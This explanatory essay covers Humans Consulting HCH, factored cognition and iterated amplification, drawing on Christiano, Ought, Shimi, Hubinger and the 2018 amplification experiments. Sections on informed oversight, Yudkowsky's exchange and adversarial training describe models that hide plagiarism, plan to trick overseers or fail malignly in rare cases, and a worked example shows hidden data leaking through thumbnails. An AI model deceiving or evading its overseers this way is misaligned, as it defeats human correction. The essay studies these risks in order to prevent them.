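# Factored cognition and Humans Consulting HCH

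## HCH, a tree of people who consult copies of themselves

Humans Consulting HCH (HCH) is an imaginary procedure for answering questions. A person receives a question, and while she works on it she can ask copies of herself further questions, and they can ask copies of their own. Nobody can build HCH, but researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, use it as an ideal. If HCH would give trustworthy answers, perhaps a developer can train a real system to come close to it.

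HCH is meant to address a problem with supervising AI systems. Developers commonly train these systems by having people judge the output, which works as long as the people can tell good output from bad. Suppose a system proposes an economic policy, or a design for a machine with thousands of parts, and the person in charge lacks the ability or the time to check it alone. Her approval then shows that the proposal looks good to her, not that it is good. She needs help checking it, but if the help comes from another AI system, she has to know that system is honest. HCH starts with copies of her as the helpers, because she has the least reason to doubt their motives.

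### The definition

Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted online in January 2016, describes a hypothetical man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. When Hugh types in a question, the machine returns exactly the answer he would give if he had the same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name HCH is also recursive, since it stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

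The recursion fits on one line. Write H(Q, f) for the answer that a person H gives to Q when she may put any questions she likes to a source of answers f. Then

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH).

HCH appears on both sides of the equation, which is harmless in some cases and causes trouble in others. H is a human being, and the equation treats her as a black box that takes in a question and some replies and returns an answer. Each person answering one question is a *node* of the tree, and the node that receives the original question is the *root*. A node's *decomposition* is the way she splits her question into subquestions and combines the replies. Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that HCH is a family of procedures, one for each choice of person and of how long each copy gets to think.

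Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what a person would conclude if they could think the matter through properly. He added that it has plenty of problems. A wiki version of *Humans Consulting HCH* calls it "a pretty problematic model", though one with few competitors.

The ambition is clearer in *Implementing our considered judgment*, an earlier essay by Christiano on Arbital. How long a flight takes depends on the weather, the congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew. The crew's competence depends on each member's, which in turn depends on many psychological facts. Ideally, one would know the right answers to all these other questions before answering the first. So Christiano imagines spending a few days on a question with an oracle that answers any other question with whatever he would have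 concluded about it by the same process. If the oracle's answers already match the ones he reaches with its help, further reflection changes nothing, and he calls that state a reflective equilibrium.

### A multiplication, two levels down

Ought, a non-profit that spent several years studying how far people can break thinking into pieces, gives a small example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each person has 15 minutes and a workspace that shows her the question, the subquestions she has asked so far with their replies, and a space for her own reply. The person at the root is asked "What is 351 * 5019?" Ought writes out only the root's workspace, so the table shows one plausible version of the level below.

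| Node | Question | Subquestions and replies | Answer sent up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 351 × 5019 | 300 × 5019 → 1,505,700; 50 × 5019 → 250,950; 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 → 1,761,669 | 1,761,669 |
| First copy | 300 × 5019 | 3 × 5019 → 15,057; 15,057 × 100 → 1,505,700 | 1,505,700 |
| Second copy | 50 × 5019 | 5 × 5019 → 25,095; 25,095 × 10 → 250,950 | 250,950 |
| Third copy | 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 | 1,505,700 + 250,950 → 1,756,650; 1,756,650 + 5,019 → 1,761,669 | 1,761,669 |

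The root does hardly any arithmetic. She splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1, works out 1 × 5019 herself, and leaves even the final sum to somebody else. She could not have written that last subquestion at the start, because it contains the replies to the first two, so a node works out the decomposition as she goes. The person two levels down who multiplies 3 by 5019 does not know why the product is needed. If she gets it wrong, the first copy will most likely multiply the wrong number by 100 and send the result up to the root. Ought notes more generally that a bad reply in the middle of the tree can spoil the result if the people who use it are not careful, and that a mistake by the root spoils it outright.

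The example also depends on Ought's convention that every sub-call is instantaneous, so the root gets each reply at once, however much work went on below. If sub-calls took real time, the work of the whole tree would have to fit inside the root's own 15 minutes, and she would gain little by delegating. With real people, sub-calls do take time, so the organiser has to compromise. He can stop the root's clock while she waits, but then she gets extra time to think. He can require her to write a small program in advance that combines the replies, but this limits what she can do with them. Ought prefers a third option, in which he stops the clock and, when the reply arrives, hands the workspace to a different worker who has only the written notes to go on.

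Richard Kennaway objected in the comments on Christiano's post that the machine is no help unless it simulates Hugh faster than Hugh can think, and that even a fast machine only gives Hugh the answer he would have reached unaided. The first point is correct, and it is the reason for the convention. The second depends on how long the unaided Hugh has. He would not reach most of these answers in 15 minutes, though he might in centuries. But treating the machine as equivalent to centuries of thinking requires an argument that many short stretches of Hugh's thinking are as good as one long stretch, and the definition doesn't include one.

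To make the tree finite, Ought gives each workspace a budget of calls. On one natural way of counting, the root in the example starts with nine. She sends off "300 × 5019" with permission to use up to three, one for the copy who receives it and two for whoever that copy asks. The reply comes back with a count of the calls used, and the root subtracts it from what she has left. Three subquestions at three calls each use up the nine. The people at the bottom have no calls left and must answer without consulting anyone. Ought gets HCH proper by letting the budget grow without limit, but it cares about the finite version because it hopes for a guarantee that some finite amount of work is enough to reach any achievable quality of answer.

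### The factored cognition hypothesis

The definition of HCH does not guarantee good answers. In his earlier essay, Christiano imagines giving a four-year-old an oracle that returns her own considered judgment, then asking her about political economy. The recursion is as well specified for her as for anyone else, but her answer would probably be no better than her first reaction. He thinks she would also play terrible chess with the oracle, whereas an adult with the same help would probably play perfectly, because an adult knows to go through the moves one by one and to ask how to approach a question in the first place. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that a threshold of competence exists, with adults who have a few days to think above it and small children below it. If there is no such threshold, the child's failure is some evidence that adults would fail in the same way on harder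 questions, although he adds that an adult's considered judgment would still probably be much wiser than the adult.

HCH would be powerful if the *factored cognition hypothesis* is true, meaning that many short pieces of work, each by someone who sees only a little of the whole, can add up to hard thinking. Ought's *Factored Cognition* presents this as an open question and illustrates it with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, a person can look things up, do sums and weigh considerations, but she cannot learn enough physics to describe a field theory in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. She can do much more if she can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who each have 15 minutes of their own but work so fast that she sees their replies immediately. If every copy can also delegate to 100 copies, and so on, the question is which tasks, if any, remain out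 of reach.

HCH is still well described if the answer is "most of them". The hypothesis can also hold for only some kinds of work, or only for adults who are given a day rather than 15 minutes.

A tree of this kind can run any computer program, provided that nodes may use *pointers*, references that let a node pass on a piece of data without reading it. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works in tiny steps, and a person with 15 minutes can carry out any one of them and leave the next to a copy. But a hall full of clerks with a rule book could also run an excellent chess program that someone else wrote, without knowing how a knight moves. Ought (2018), in the transcript of a talk, rightly concludes that if the tree cannot solve a problem, the reason is that people working on short tasks could not come up with the program, never that the tree could not run it.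 Ought suggests that a node should first ask one copy which approach to take, and then ask a second copy to carry it out. Much of the dispute about factored cognition is over whether choosing an approach is any easier than solving the original problem.

### When the recursion ends, and when it does not

Kennaway also asked under Christiano's post how the recursion ever stops. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then the simulated Hugh does the same, and so does the next one. A user called Vaniver agreed that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies is infinite and none of them does any work. The recursion can stop if Hugh answers what he can and splits up only what is too complicated. Asked to prove a conjecture, he might see that he could do it given three lemmas and ask for each one. The copy who gets the first lemma might need three smaller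 ones, and eventually a copy can write down a proof without asking for help. Copies in different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times, which is wasteful but harmless. To avoid going in circles, Hugh can send down a record of how the question arose, and a copy who is stuck can report having made no progress.

Kennaway then stated the condition more precisely. Hugh should ask the machine only questions that are smaller than the one he is answering, under some ordering in which questions cannot keep getting smaller forever. If he follows this rule and always does the same thing given the same question and replies, HCH has exactly one value for every question. Hugh answers the smallest questions without the machine, the next smallest depend only on those, and so on up. Christiano's example in *Implementing our considered judgment* is chess. To find out whether White wins from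 a position, a node asks the same question about every position White can reach in one move, and the chain ends at checkmate.

The recursion does not always end, because chess positions can repeat. Suppose play can only alternate between two positions, so that the node at each asks about the other. If the machine returns "White wins" for both, each node's answer agrees with the reply she gets. The same is true if it returns "Black wins" for both. The correct answer is a draw, but nothing in the recursion favors it over the other two. In general, HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH) is an equation to solve, and when questions do not get smaller it can have many solutions, which mathematicians call *fixed points*. For the Hugh who passes a question on unchanged, every possible answer is a solution.

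Having too few solutions is less of a worry. If a stubborn Hugh always gives the opposite of the machine's reply to the same yes-or-no question, no definite answer is a solution. But a machine that replies "yes" at random half the time is a solution, because Hugh then also answers "yes" half the time. Christiano notes that Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees at least one solution once random answers are allowed. A budget of calls removes the ambiguity, because each copy has a smaller budget than its caller, so no chain of calls can return to its starting point. A bigger budget doesn't necessarily make the answers converge, though, since with the stubborn Hugh each extra level reverses the answer.

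The commenter cousin_it gave an example of a possible bad solution, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into replying with the same text, whatever the question was. If the machine always returns this text, Hugh reads it and always returns it too, so the equation holds. A milder case is a tree in which every copy is convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. In the comments under his post, Christiano conceded that the person alone does not determine HCH where questions do not get smaller. He would not count on a method "magically finding the answer", and if there is a bad solution, somebody has to do separate work to rule it out.

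Christiano had met the same difficulty in the earlier essay, where he calls the self-copying answer a virus. He thought the extreme case unlikely, because Hugh can answer some questions without consulting anything and would be unlikely to answer those with a virus. He worried more about a partial version, in which harmful answers spread through a network of related questions without copying themselves perfectly. Since Hugh can use as many copies as he likes in the ideal, he proposed that Hugh have every step examined and ask of any answer whether reading it would lead him into a mistake. This helps only if checking removes more errors than it adds. Christiano's intuition was that careful checking would, and his fallback if it didn't was to let Hugh ask only questions smaller than the one he was given.

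The fallback is useful because it rules out answers that survive only by supporting themselves, but a persuasive falsehood can still enter the tree. For example, a person low in the tree might search through thousands of candidate arguments and pick the one that convinces her most, and everyone above her may then believe it. Christiano also lists this case as a danger of brute-force search.

### A billion people for a day each

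In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it proposed an example tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and can make ten queries to the level below. The root is one person, the second level has ten, the third a hundred, and the tenth a billion. That comes to 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about three million years of work. Nine in ten of these people are on the bottom level and have nobody to ask.

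Christiano said that the hardest problem such a tree could solve depends on the human, and guessed that it was in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if nodes can use pointers. He also said that it is hard to know and that most people are less optimistic. In the thread's highest-rated comment, cousin_it replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for the people at the different levels, but the thread contains no answer.

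Christiano's guess deserves about as much weight as he gave it. The tree's three million years are divided among people who each work for one day, so the total is misleading if it is read as the time one physicist would have to find general relativity. Whatever a person learns by working through examples is lost when her day ends, except for what she writes in her reply, and anything found on the bottom level passes through nine more people before it affects the root's answer. But the tree doesn't have to work as a physicist does. It can try far more candidate theories than any physicist could, and can assign new people to check each step. The number of person-days alone doesn't settle whether these advantages make up for the lost understanding.

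### Three readings of HCH

People who argue about HCH often mean different things by it. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* distinguishes three interpretations and rejects a fourth, that HCH is a scientific explanation of enlightened judgment. HCH cannot explain enlightened judgment the way a theory of lightning explains lightning, because there are no naturally occurring enlightened judgments to check it against.

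HCH can also be read as a philosophical definition of enlightened judgment. People have intuitions about such judgment, for instance that it should take in many perspectives on a problem, or that it should not change unless new information arrives. On this reading, HCH succeeds if it is simple and fits the intuitions that matter for the purpose, which for Shimi is aligning a system that answers questions. One can test the definition with awkward cases, such as one Shimi adapts from Joe Collman, who first raised it about debates between AI systems. If H is an altruist who wants whatever is best for the world, she may respond to a minor question by answering a much more important one, such as how to cure a cancer. That might be admirable, but it is hardly an enlightened judgment about the question she received. The equation's many solutions matter here as well, because a brainwashing text can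 satisfy the definition, and nobody means that by enlightened judgment.

Shimi's second reading treats HCH as an intermediate alignment scheme, more specific than a statement of what one wants but less specific than a plan for training a system. He compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that defines what someone truly wants as what she would want if she had all the facts, time to consider every option and a good understanding of her own biases. That definition doesn't suggest how to build a system that satisfies it, whereas HCH has a structure that an engineer can imitate. Christiano's post lists some imitations, including one in which a prediction algorithm guesses what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. Iterated amplification is a training scheme with HCH as its ideal. A researcher working on this reading assumes that HCH is what she wants,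 and asks how closely she can approximate it and what resources this takes compared with other ways of building a capable system. Shimi places Ought's experiments with people under this reading, and warns against treating them as evidence about whether HCH is aligned with human wishes.

On the third reading, HCH is a model of computation, like the Turing machine. Nobody can state formally what the H, a cooperative and reasonable human, does, so researchers usually replace her with something simpler, either a program or an *oracle* (a black box that returns correct answers to some class of problems). They then prove which questions the tree can answer and how much computation it needs. Abram Demski has recast HCH as a kind of oracle machine that can answer questions about its own behaviour, so that he could compare it with other formal models of reasoning. He found no reason to expect that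 HCH would by default have the guarantees of rationality that one of those models has. It might have some of them if the human reliably noticed and repaired inconsistencies in the tree's answers, but this is an assumption about the human, whom the formal model leaves out.

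## Christiano's case that a trained system can inherit trust from the tree

Nobody can run HCH, so a developer who wants its answers has to train a system to give them without the tree. Christiano proposes doing this through *iterated amplification*. A person answers questions with help from the current version of a model, the next version learns from her answers, and she repeats the process with the improved model. If the person is trustworthy and every round of training preserves that trustworthiness, the final model should be trustworthy too, even if it is far more capable than she is.

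In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano defined alignment, or more exactly intent alignment, as an AI system trying to do what its user wants it to do. A system that is trustworthy in this sense can still make mistakes.

### One round of training, and the next

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the most specific account of the scheme. The developer starts with a person H and a model X that answers at random. H receives a question and writes a subquestion, which X answers. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion, and after a fixed number of subquestions she answers the original question. In this step, called *amplification*, H and several copies of X work together as a single, more capable answerer. The developer then uses ordinary supervised learning to train X to immediately give the answer that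 H reached with its help. This second step is called *distillation*.

At first X's replies are nonsense, so H can only answer the questions she could have answered alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then break a slightly harder question into pieces that X can handle, and X learns to answer the harder question in one step. As X improves, so do the answers H can give with its help, and X learns to copy those too.

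A person is slow and expensive, so Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which subquestions H would write and how she would combine the replies. This model stands in for her and produces the answers that X learns from. Its job is easier than X's, since it only has to learn how she divides a question. But the replies it receives keep changing as X improves, so it has to keep learning from H throughout training.

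The scheme closely resembles AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves, a search that calls on the network many times finds better ones, and the network learns to suggest those. But the rules of the game determine who won, whereas iterated amplification has no outside score. Its only standard for a good answer is how H divides the question and weighs the replies. Suppose she is comparing two designs for a transit system. She might ask about the cost, usefulness and risks of each, but she has to decide how to weigh worse service for one group of passengers against a saving for everyone. X has to learn these value judgements from her along with the facts.

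### HCH as the fixed point

Suppose training is perfect and H asks ten subquestions each time. After the first round, the model answers as H would alone. After the second, it answers as she would after consulting ten people who work alone, so it does the work of 11 people. After the third, it does the work of 111. After ten rounds it matches cousin_it's ten-level tree, but the developer never has to run that tree. In the tenth round, each training example requires one person's work and ten calls to the model from the ninth round.

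After training, the final model answers questions directly, without the tree, and may use a shortcut very different from the way H divided the problem. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. The drawback is that nobody can check an answer by reading the subquestions behind it.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, shows why HCH is the limit of this process. He writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which H answers a question with access to a model M. In the notation used earlier, Amp(M) answers Q with H(Q, M). Training changes M to make it more like Amp(M), and there is nothing left to change once the two agree on every question, that is, once

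M(Q) = H(Q, M).

This is the equation that defines HCH, with M in place of HCH. So a model that perfectly imitates its own amplified version is HCH, or one of the solutions if the equation has several. Hubinger adds that reaching this limit would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. The equation describes the target of imitation but not how close a real training run will get to it.

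Building up from a blank model also offers some protection against bad solutions such as the brainwashing text. If training is perfect, every answer in a later round traces back to people who worked without help, so the text can appear only if somebody in the tree writes it. But real training makes errors, and a text introduced by an error could perpetuate itself.

### A predictor or a reinforcement learner

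Christiano's original post defines versions of HCH for algorithms that a developer could run. In *HCH with a predictor*, an algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting P's own predictions of the same kind. P only has to predict one person who has P as her helper, whereas predicting HCH itself would require P to guess the outcome of the entire tree. Christiano expects the predictions to be worse, but the system is easier to build. In the comments, Rafael Harth described it as an endless series of training runs in which the first model learns to predict the person alone, the second learns to predict the person with the first model's help, and so on. Imitative amplification is a practical way to approximate HCH with a predictor.

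*Max-HCH* uses a reinforcement learner, an algorithm that tries out answers and learns to give those that score well. A person grades each answer after consulting the same learner. She no longer needs to be able to write the answer, even with help, as long as she can recognise a good one. For example, the learner might find a proof that nobody in the tree would have thought of, and she can ask for help in checking every line. But the learner also scores well with a false proof if she and her helpers miss the mistake. A predictor would not be rewarded for that proof if she would not have written it, because the prediction would be wrong.

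Neither version can be more capable than its underlying algorithm. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH can probably match its learner and that HCH with a predictor probably cannot match its predictor. He also thought that the more guarded the person is about what she reads and accepts, the more likely the system is to reflect her interests, but the less it can do. He left open whether a prudent person can have both safety and capability.

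### Four conditions for the transfer of trust

Christiano's argument for safety is not that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. In a 2018 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he said that misalignment doesn't appear by magic. It comes from optimisation, meaning a search for whatever best achieves some goal, when the goal is one that people would reject. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such search, put them together in a way that adds capability without adding a harmful search, and repeat. Trust in the person then carries over to the tree, and from the tree to the model, if four things are true:

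1. Each person behaves well on the questions she actually receives.
2. People can divide the task into pieces that they can handle.
3. Combining the pieces adds no harmful optimisation.
4. The trained model behaves as the tree would, including on inputs unlike those in its training.

Even a kind and sensible person in the tree can act badly if she misunderstands a question or reads a message written to manipulate her. William Saunders has suggested that a team of safety researchers write a manual on how to divide questions and test how people apply it, so that safety does not depend on good intentions alone. Christiano expects that people would sometimes behave badly if they could read inputs of any length and complexity, so he would show them only small ones. This restriction also prevents them from using any abilities that depend on seeing large inputs.

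Whether people can divide the task is again the question of factored cognition, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training requires less than it first appears to. If ten copies of a model do only 10% better than one, the next model can still learn from the improvement. The copies can also work one after another, which suits tasks that are hard to do in parallel, and they avoid the office politics of human teams. This is a fair point about a single round, but the improvements have to continue. A team that has improved ten times may get stuck on the eleventh because the next step needs an idea that nobody can reach in pieces. Hubinger's example is an intuitive flash of insight, if no tree of people can reproduce one.

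Much of the literature separates the condition about the trained model from the rest. Hubinger asks whether people would like a model that really pursued its training objective (*outer alignment*), and separately whether training would produce such a model (*inner alignment*). Since the objective in imitative amplification is to match HCH, outer alignment depends on whether HCH is aligned. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, a machine learning researcher, credits Christiano with a similar division. One part of the problem is that people find it hard to tell good actions from bad ones, and the other is that the system must avoid catastrophic failures. Amplification mainly addresses the first part, by helping the person judge actions.

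### A review in which every sub-answer is true

A tree can give a wrong answer even when every person in it is honest and correct. Suppose the person at the root is asked, "Does this photo app leak private data?" The app has hundreds of functions, too many for her to read, so for each one she asks a copy of herself whether that function, by itself, would disclose private data.

One function makes a thumbnail of each photo and hides the user's contact list in faint variations of colour. It has no access to the network, so by itself it discloses nothing. Another function uploads thumbnails to a public gallery. It never reads the contact list, and the users have agreed to share their thumbnails. The copies checking these two functions correctly reply that each is harmless. The root gets the same true reply about all the other functions and concludes that the app is safe, but anybody who downloads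 a thumbnail and knows the encoding can read the contacts.

The root wrongly assumed that a program made of functions that leak nothing must itself leak nothing. She can fix the review by adding the subquestion "Can private data pass from one function to another until it reaches one that sends it out?" The copy who receives this question doesn't have to read the whole program either, because she can ask what each function takes in and where its output goes.

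| Function | Would it disclose private data by itself? | What can its output contain? | Where does its output go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make thumbnail | No | The photo and the contact list | To the upload function |
| Upload thumbnail | No | Whatever is in the thumbnail | To a public server |

Each reply in the last two columns still concerns one function, but it describes that function's connections. The copy follows these connections and finds a path from the contact list to the public server.

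We can call a decomposition *sound* if right sub-answers yield a right answer and the tree catches wrong sub-answers or limits their effect. The original review was not sound, because right sub-answers led to a wrong conclusion. The added subquestion fixes this for data that passes directly between functions, but not necessarily for less obvious routes. For instance, one function could encode the contacts in the time at which it saves a file, and another could read that time. The root has to ask about every way one function can affect another, and nothing in the definition of HCH supplies a question she doesn't think of.

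Wrong sub-answers are a separate problem. If the copy who reads the thumbnail function overlooks the hidden contacts, the path is missing from the table and the root again concludes that the app is safe. She could catch the mistake by sending the same function to a second copy. She could also limit the damage by requiring the app to blur every thumbnail slightly before uploading it, which would destroy a faint pattern even if nobody had noticed it.

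### The argument by induction

The case for transferring trust is an argument by mathematical induction. Let A[0] be the first model, and let A[n+1] be the model that results from distilling the team of H and many copies of A[n]. A[0] is aligned, because it is weak and simple or because it copies H. If A[n] is aligned, so is the team, and if distillation is also faithful, so is A[n+1]. Every model in the series is therefore aligned. In an early summary of the scheme, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the argument requires distillation and amplification to both robustly preserve alignment, and at least some human experts to be able to keep amplifying to arbitrarily high capability.

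Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objected in 2018 that "preserving alignment" is not a valid concept, because a system is aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence which messages people send. Armstrong accepts that some procedure could probably ensure that if A[n] is aligned on the tasks it attempts, T[n], using the actions available to it, P[n], then A[n+1] is also aligned on T[n] using P[n]. But developers want A[n+1] because it will do more, so it has to be aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1], which the procedure doesn't ensure.

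He also argued that a helper who sees only a fragment cannot tell whether an action is good. Killing a pigeon may be fine in a city with too many of them, but not if it is the last male of its species. H could send the full context to every helper, but she would then lose the benefit of dividing the work. To write instructions that cover every trade-off a helper might meet, she would already need to have solved the problem of specifying what people value.

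Armstrong's objection succeeds if "aligned" means "does the right thing", since nobody has shown that doing the right thing on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. Defenders of the scheme replied that a different property has to pass from round to round, which Christiano calls *corrigibility*. A corrigible helper tries to help the user while keeping her in control, so it asks her when it is unsure about the pigeon. Christiano's intuition is that corrigibility is much easier to learn than detailed human values, and that it tends to repair itself, because a helper that wants the user to stay in control also wants to find out where she isn't. Armstrong answered that he had repeatedly failed to get a strong form of corrigibility to work, and that corrigibility does not address contradictions in what people want.

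Corrigibility is a better candidate for the induction because it doesn't refer to particular tasks, but the claim that it repairs itself rests on intuition. A commenter on Christiano's proposals also identified a gap in the inductive step. Suppose A[n] performs well on average and never works against the user's control. The team that trains A[n+1] must then notice any tendency in the new model to work against the user, however rarely it would show. A[n] can perform well on average and still miss rare cases, and the fact that it never works against the user does not make it good at detecting when another model would. The induction therefore also requires that each model can detect such violations in the models it helps to train, and that each round passes on this ability.

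### Five small problems in 2018

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested whether the loop learns anything when the model's target depends on the model itself and there is no outside score. They used five computer science problems in which the model, X, sees a long list of facts, such as every link in a network, and has to answer questions about it.

| Problem | Typical question | One step of the decomposition | Calls to the decomposition algorithm |
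|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffling | Where is this item after 2k shuffles? | Ask where k shuffles take it, then where k more take it from there | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition of x, then ask for the value of each variable in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings matching this pattern add up to? | Ask with the first blank set to 0, then to 1, and add | 10,000 |
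| Linked groups | Which label belongs to the group containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the path, then for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

A hand-written algorithm, rather than a person, played the role of H and divided the questions. It never saw the whole list of facts, but it could get correct replies to elementary questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item. A second model learned to copy this algorithm, and X learned from the answers that the two models produced together. The problems grew from 8 elements to 64 as X became more accurate.

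For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models directly on the correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five problems without seeing those answers and was at worst modestly slower. It took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because it had to produce its own targets. But direct training used tens of millions of correct examples, while the decomposition algorithm had to answer at most 24,000 calls. If a human expert had to supply the examples, this would mean much less work for the expert, though Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more calls.

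The shortest-path problem is the closest of the five to the program review, because its decomposition contains checks. To find the first point on the path from x to y, the algorithm queries X with that same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by repeating the query or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are next to x, it keeps the one that is nearer to y according to X. The question does not get smaller, so the guarantee of a single solution doesn't apply. X still improved, because comparing two candidates tends to remove the worse one. If the replies are contradictory, the algorithm can return a question mark instead of a guess.

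Checks matter because errors build up. On the shuffling problem, the amplified team was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level down, because it needed several correct replies at once. Without checks, an answer that depends on 64 independent pieces, each right 99% of the time, is right only about 53% of the time.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their results do not show whether people can divide interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would use. The training questions already covered the kinds of subquestion that would come up, whereas the designer of a realistic system would have to ensure this. The test problems were also in the same range of sizes as the training problems, so the experiment did not measure how X behaves on unfamiliar inputs. The experiment supports the claim that the training loop can be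 stable and efficient, but it provides no evidence about whether the four conditions hold.

### Exact and inexact imitation

Yudkowsky agreed that exact imitation would be valuable, because it would avoid a problem with ordinary training. If a developer rewards a system for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, for example, she can easily test whether the program solves the cube. It is much harder to show that the program does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out phone signals. If a system imitates a trustworthy person exactly, its output has the same properties as that person's output would have, so the developer doesn't have to think of every possible hidden behavior.

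Yudkowsky objects that imitating somebody exactly is harder than outperforming her. It is harder to build a Go program that plays so much like the nineteenth-century master Shūsaku that scholars can't tell them apart than to build one that beats him. A person is cleverer than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that could exactly reproduce everything a person might write in a day would need all of her abilities as well as its own, and Yudkowsky thinks it would probably be superhuman. If developers can already rely on such a system to imitate and do nothing else, they have solved most of the problem that iterated amplification is meant to solve. Otherwise, they are building their safety scheme out of an untrusted superhuman system.

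Developers can settle for a weaker system that imitates a person only roughly, but then the guarantee depends on what kind of error it makes. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was identical except for a slightly lower IQ. He would have no confidence in one that merely passes human inspection, because it could have any fault that people cannot detect. A small average difference from the person's output doesn't help much either, since a clever adversary can do harm with a few well-chosen words. And because each round imitates a team made of earlier imitations, the guarantee has to hold through many rounds.

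Christiano conceded the main point, that perfect imitation would solve the Rubik's Cube problem, but said such imitation was implausible and that his approach did not depend on it. He wants imperfect copies whose errors are failures of competence. They might "mess up all over the place", but they would not search for ways to do harm. Amplification would have to make up for the lost competence.

Christiano had considered a scheme for getting faithful imitation out of untrusted predictors. The developer would train perhaps a million different predictors, so that at least one was trustworthy, look for questions on which they disagreed, and discard the predictors that did not match a real person's answers. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take millions of samples, each a day of someone's thinking, and a millionfold increase in computation. Christiano thought that clever mathematics could reduce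 the number of samples to a few per bad predictor. But he agreed that a millionfold slowdown would make the scheme unworkable, and said that even a tenfold slowdown almost certainly would. By the time of the exchange, he had become pessimistic about this family of methods and put more hope in inspecting and verifying models.

A later idea from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, also depends on imitation being selective, but for the opposite purpose. Redwood's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* examines whether a weak, harmless model could learn skills by imitating a powerful model that may be seriously misaligned, without picking up its bad aims. It concludes that such techniques are mildly to moderately promising. If imitation can pass on skills without aims, that would help developers deal with a misaligned model. But it would also mean that in iterated amplification,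 the new model might learn the team's skills without the good aims it is meant to acquire with them.

### An overseer who knows what the model knows

Christiano's alternative to exact imitation has two parts. A more capable overseer should be able to tell when an action has a harmful side effect, and training should make sure the model doesn't fail disastrously in rare situations. He told Yudkowsky that both were hard, and that he would largely give up hope if somebody convinced him either was impossible.

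The first part is the *informed oversight* problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent A that produces an output y and receives a reward from a stronger agent B. B wants A to do its best by B's standard of value, U. If B's estimate of U(y) makes good use of everything A knows, A should expect to earn the reward by doing what B wants. But B may lack some of A's knowledge even if B is more capable. Christiano's original example was plagiarism. A painter who copies an obscure picture knows where it came from, but a better judge of painting who has never seen the original may reward the copy as new work.

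An obvious remedy is to reward A for explaining what it did. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this works badly in the cases where B needs it, because a good explanation can lower B's opinion of the action. The plagiarist may lose more reward by confessing than it gains by being informative. Christiano's preferred solution is to give the overseer access to the model's internal workings, for example by letting the two share parts of the same neural network. Imitative amplification avoids part of the problem because it trains the model to match the person's own answer, so nobody has to grade the model's. But the overseer still needs to know what the model knows to find a hidden tendency that would show only on unusual inputs.

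Christiano later tried to define how much the overseer has to know. Suppose that the overseer expects some quantity X to be about 10 and the model expects it to be about 20. If an onlooker who learned both estimates would expect 10, whatever else she learned about the two sets of estimates, then in her view the overseer has taken account of everything useful that the model knows. Writing E for her expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the model's, the condition is

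E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every reasonably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates. If the model then forms a plan to trick the overseer, the onlooker does not expect it to succeed. This is weaker than proof that it will fail, as Christiano acknowledged, and it depends on who the onlooker is. He also thought that neither HCH nor its relatives would plausibly meet the condition in practice without additional mechanisms.

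Training against rare disasters is necessary because ordinary training only improves average performance. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* notes that adding safety to the training objective guarantees safety only on average, and only while the inputs in use resemble those in training. A model that plans internally may also end up pursuing something other than its training objective. Christiano was most worried about *malign* failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, and less worried about incompetence. In early 2018 he listed adversarial training, verification and transparency as possible approaches, but called the difficulty one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might be impossible.

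In adversarial training, a second system looks for inputs that make the model fail, and the developer trains the model on whatever it finds. This process can never show that no failures are left. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the twentieth takes 12 days and the thirtieth takes 34 years. A system in wide use will meet far more situations than its testers did. Verification would prove that no input leads to bad behaviour, but it requires a formal definition of bad behaviour.

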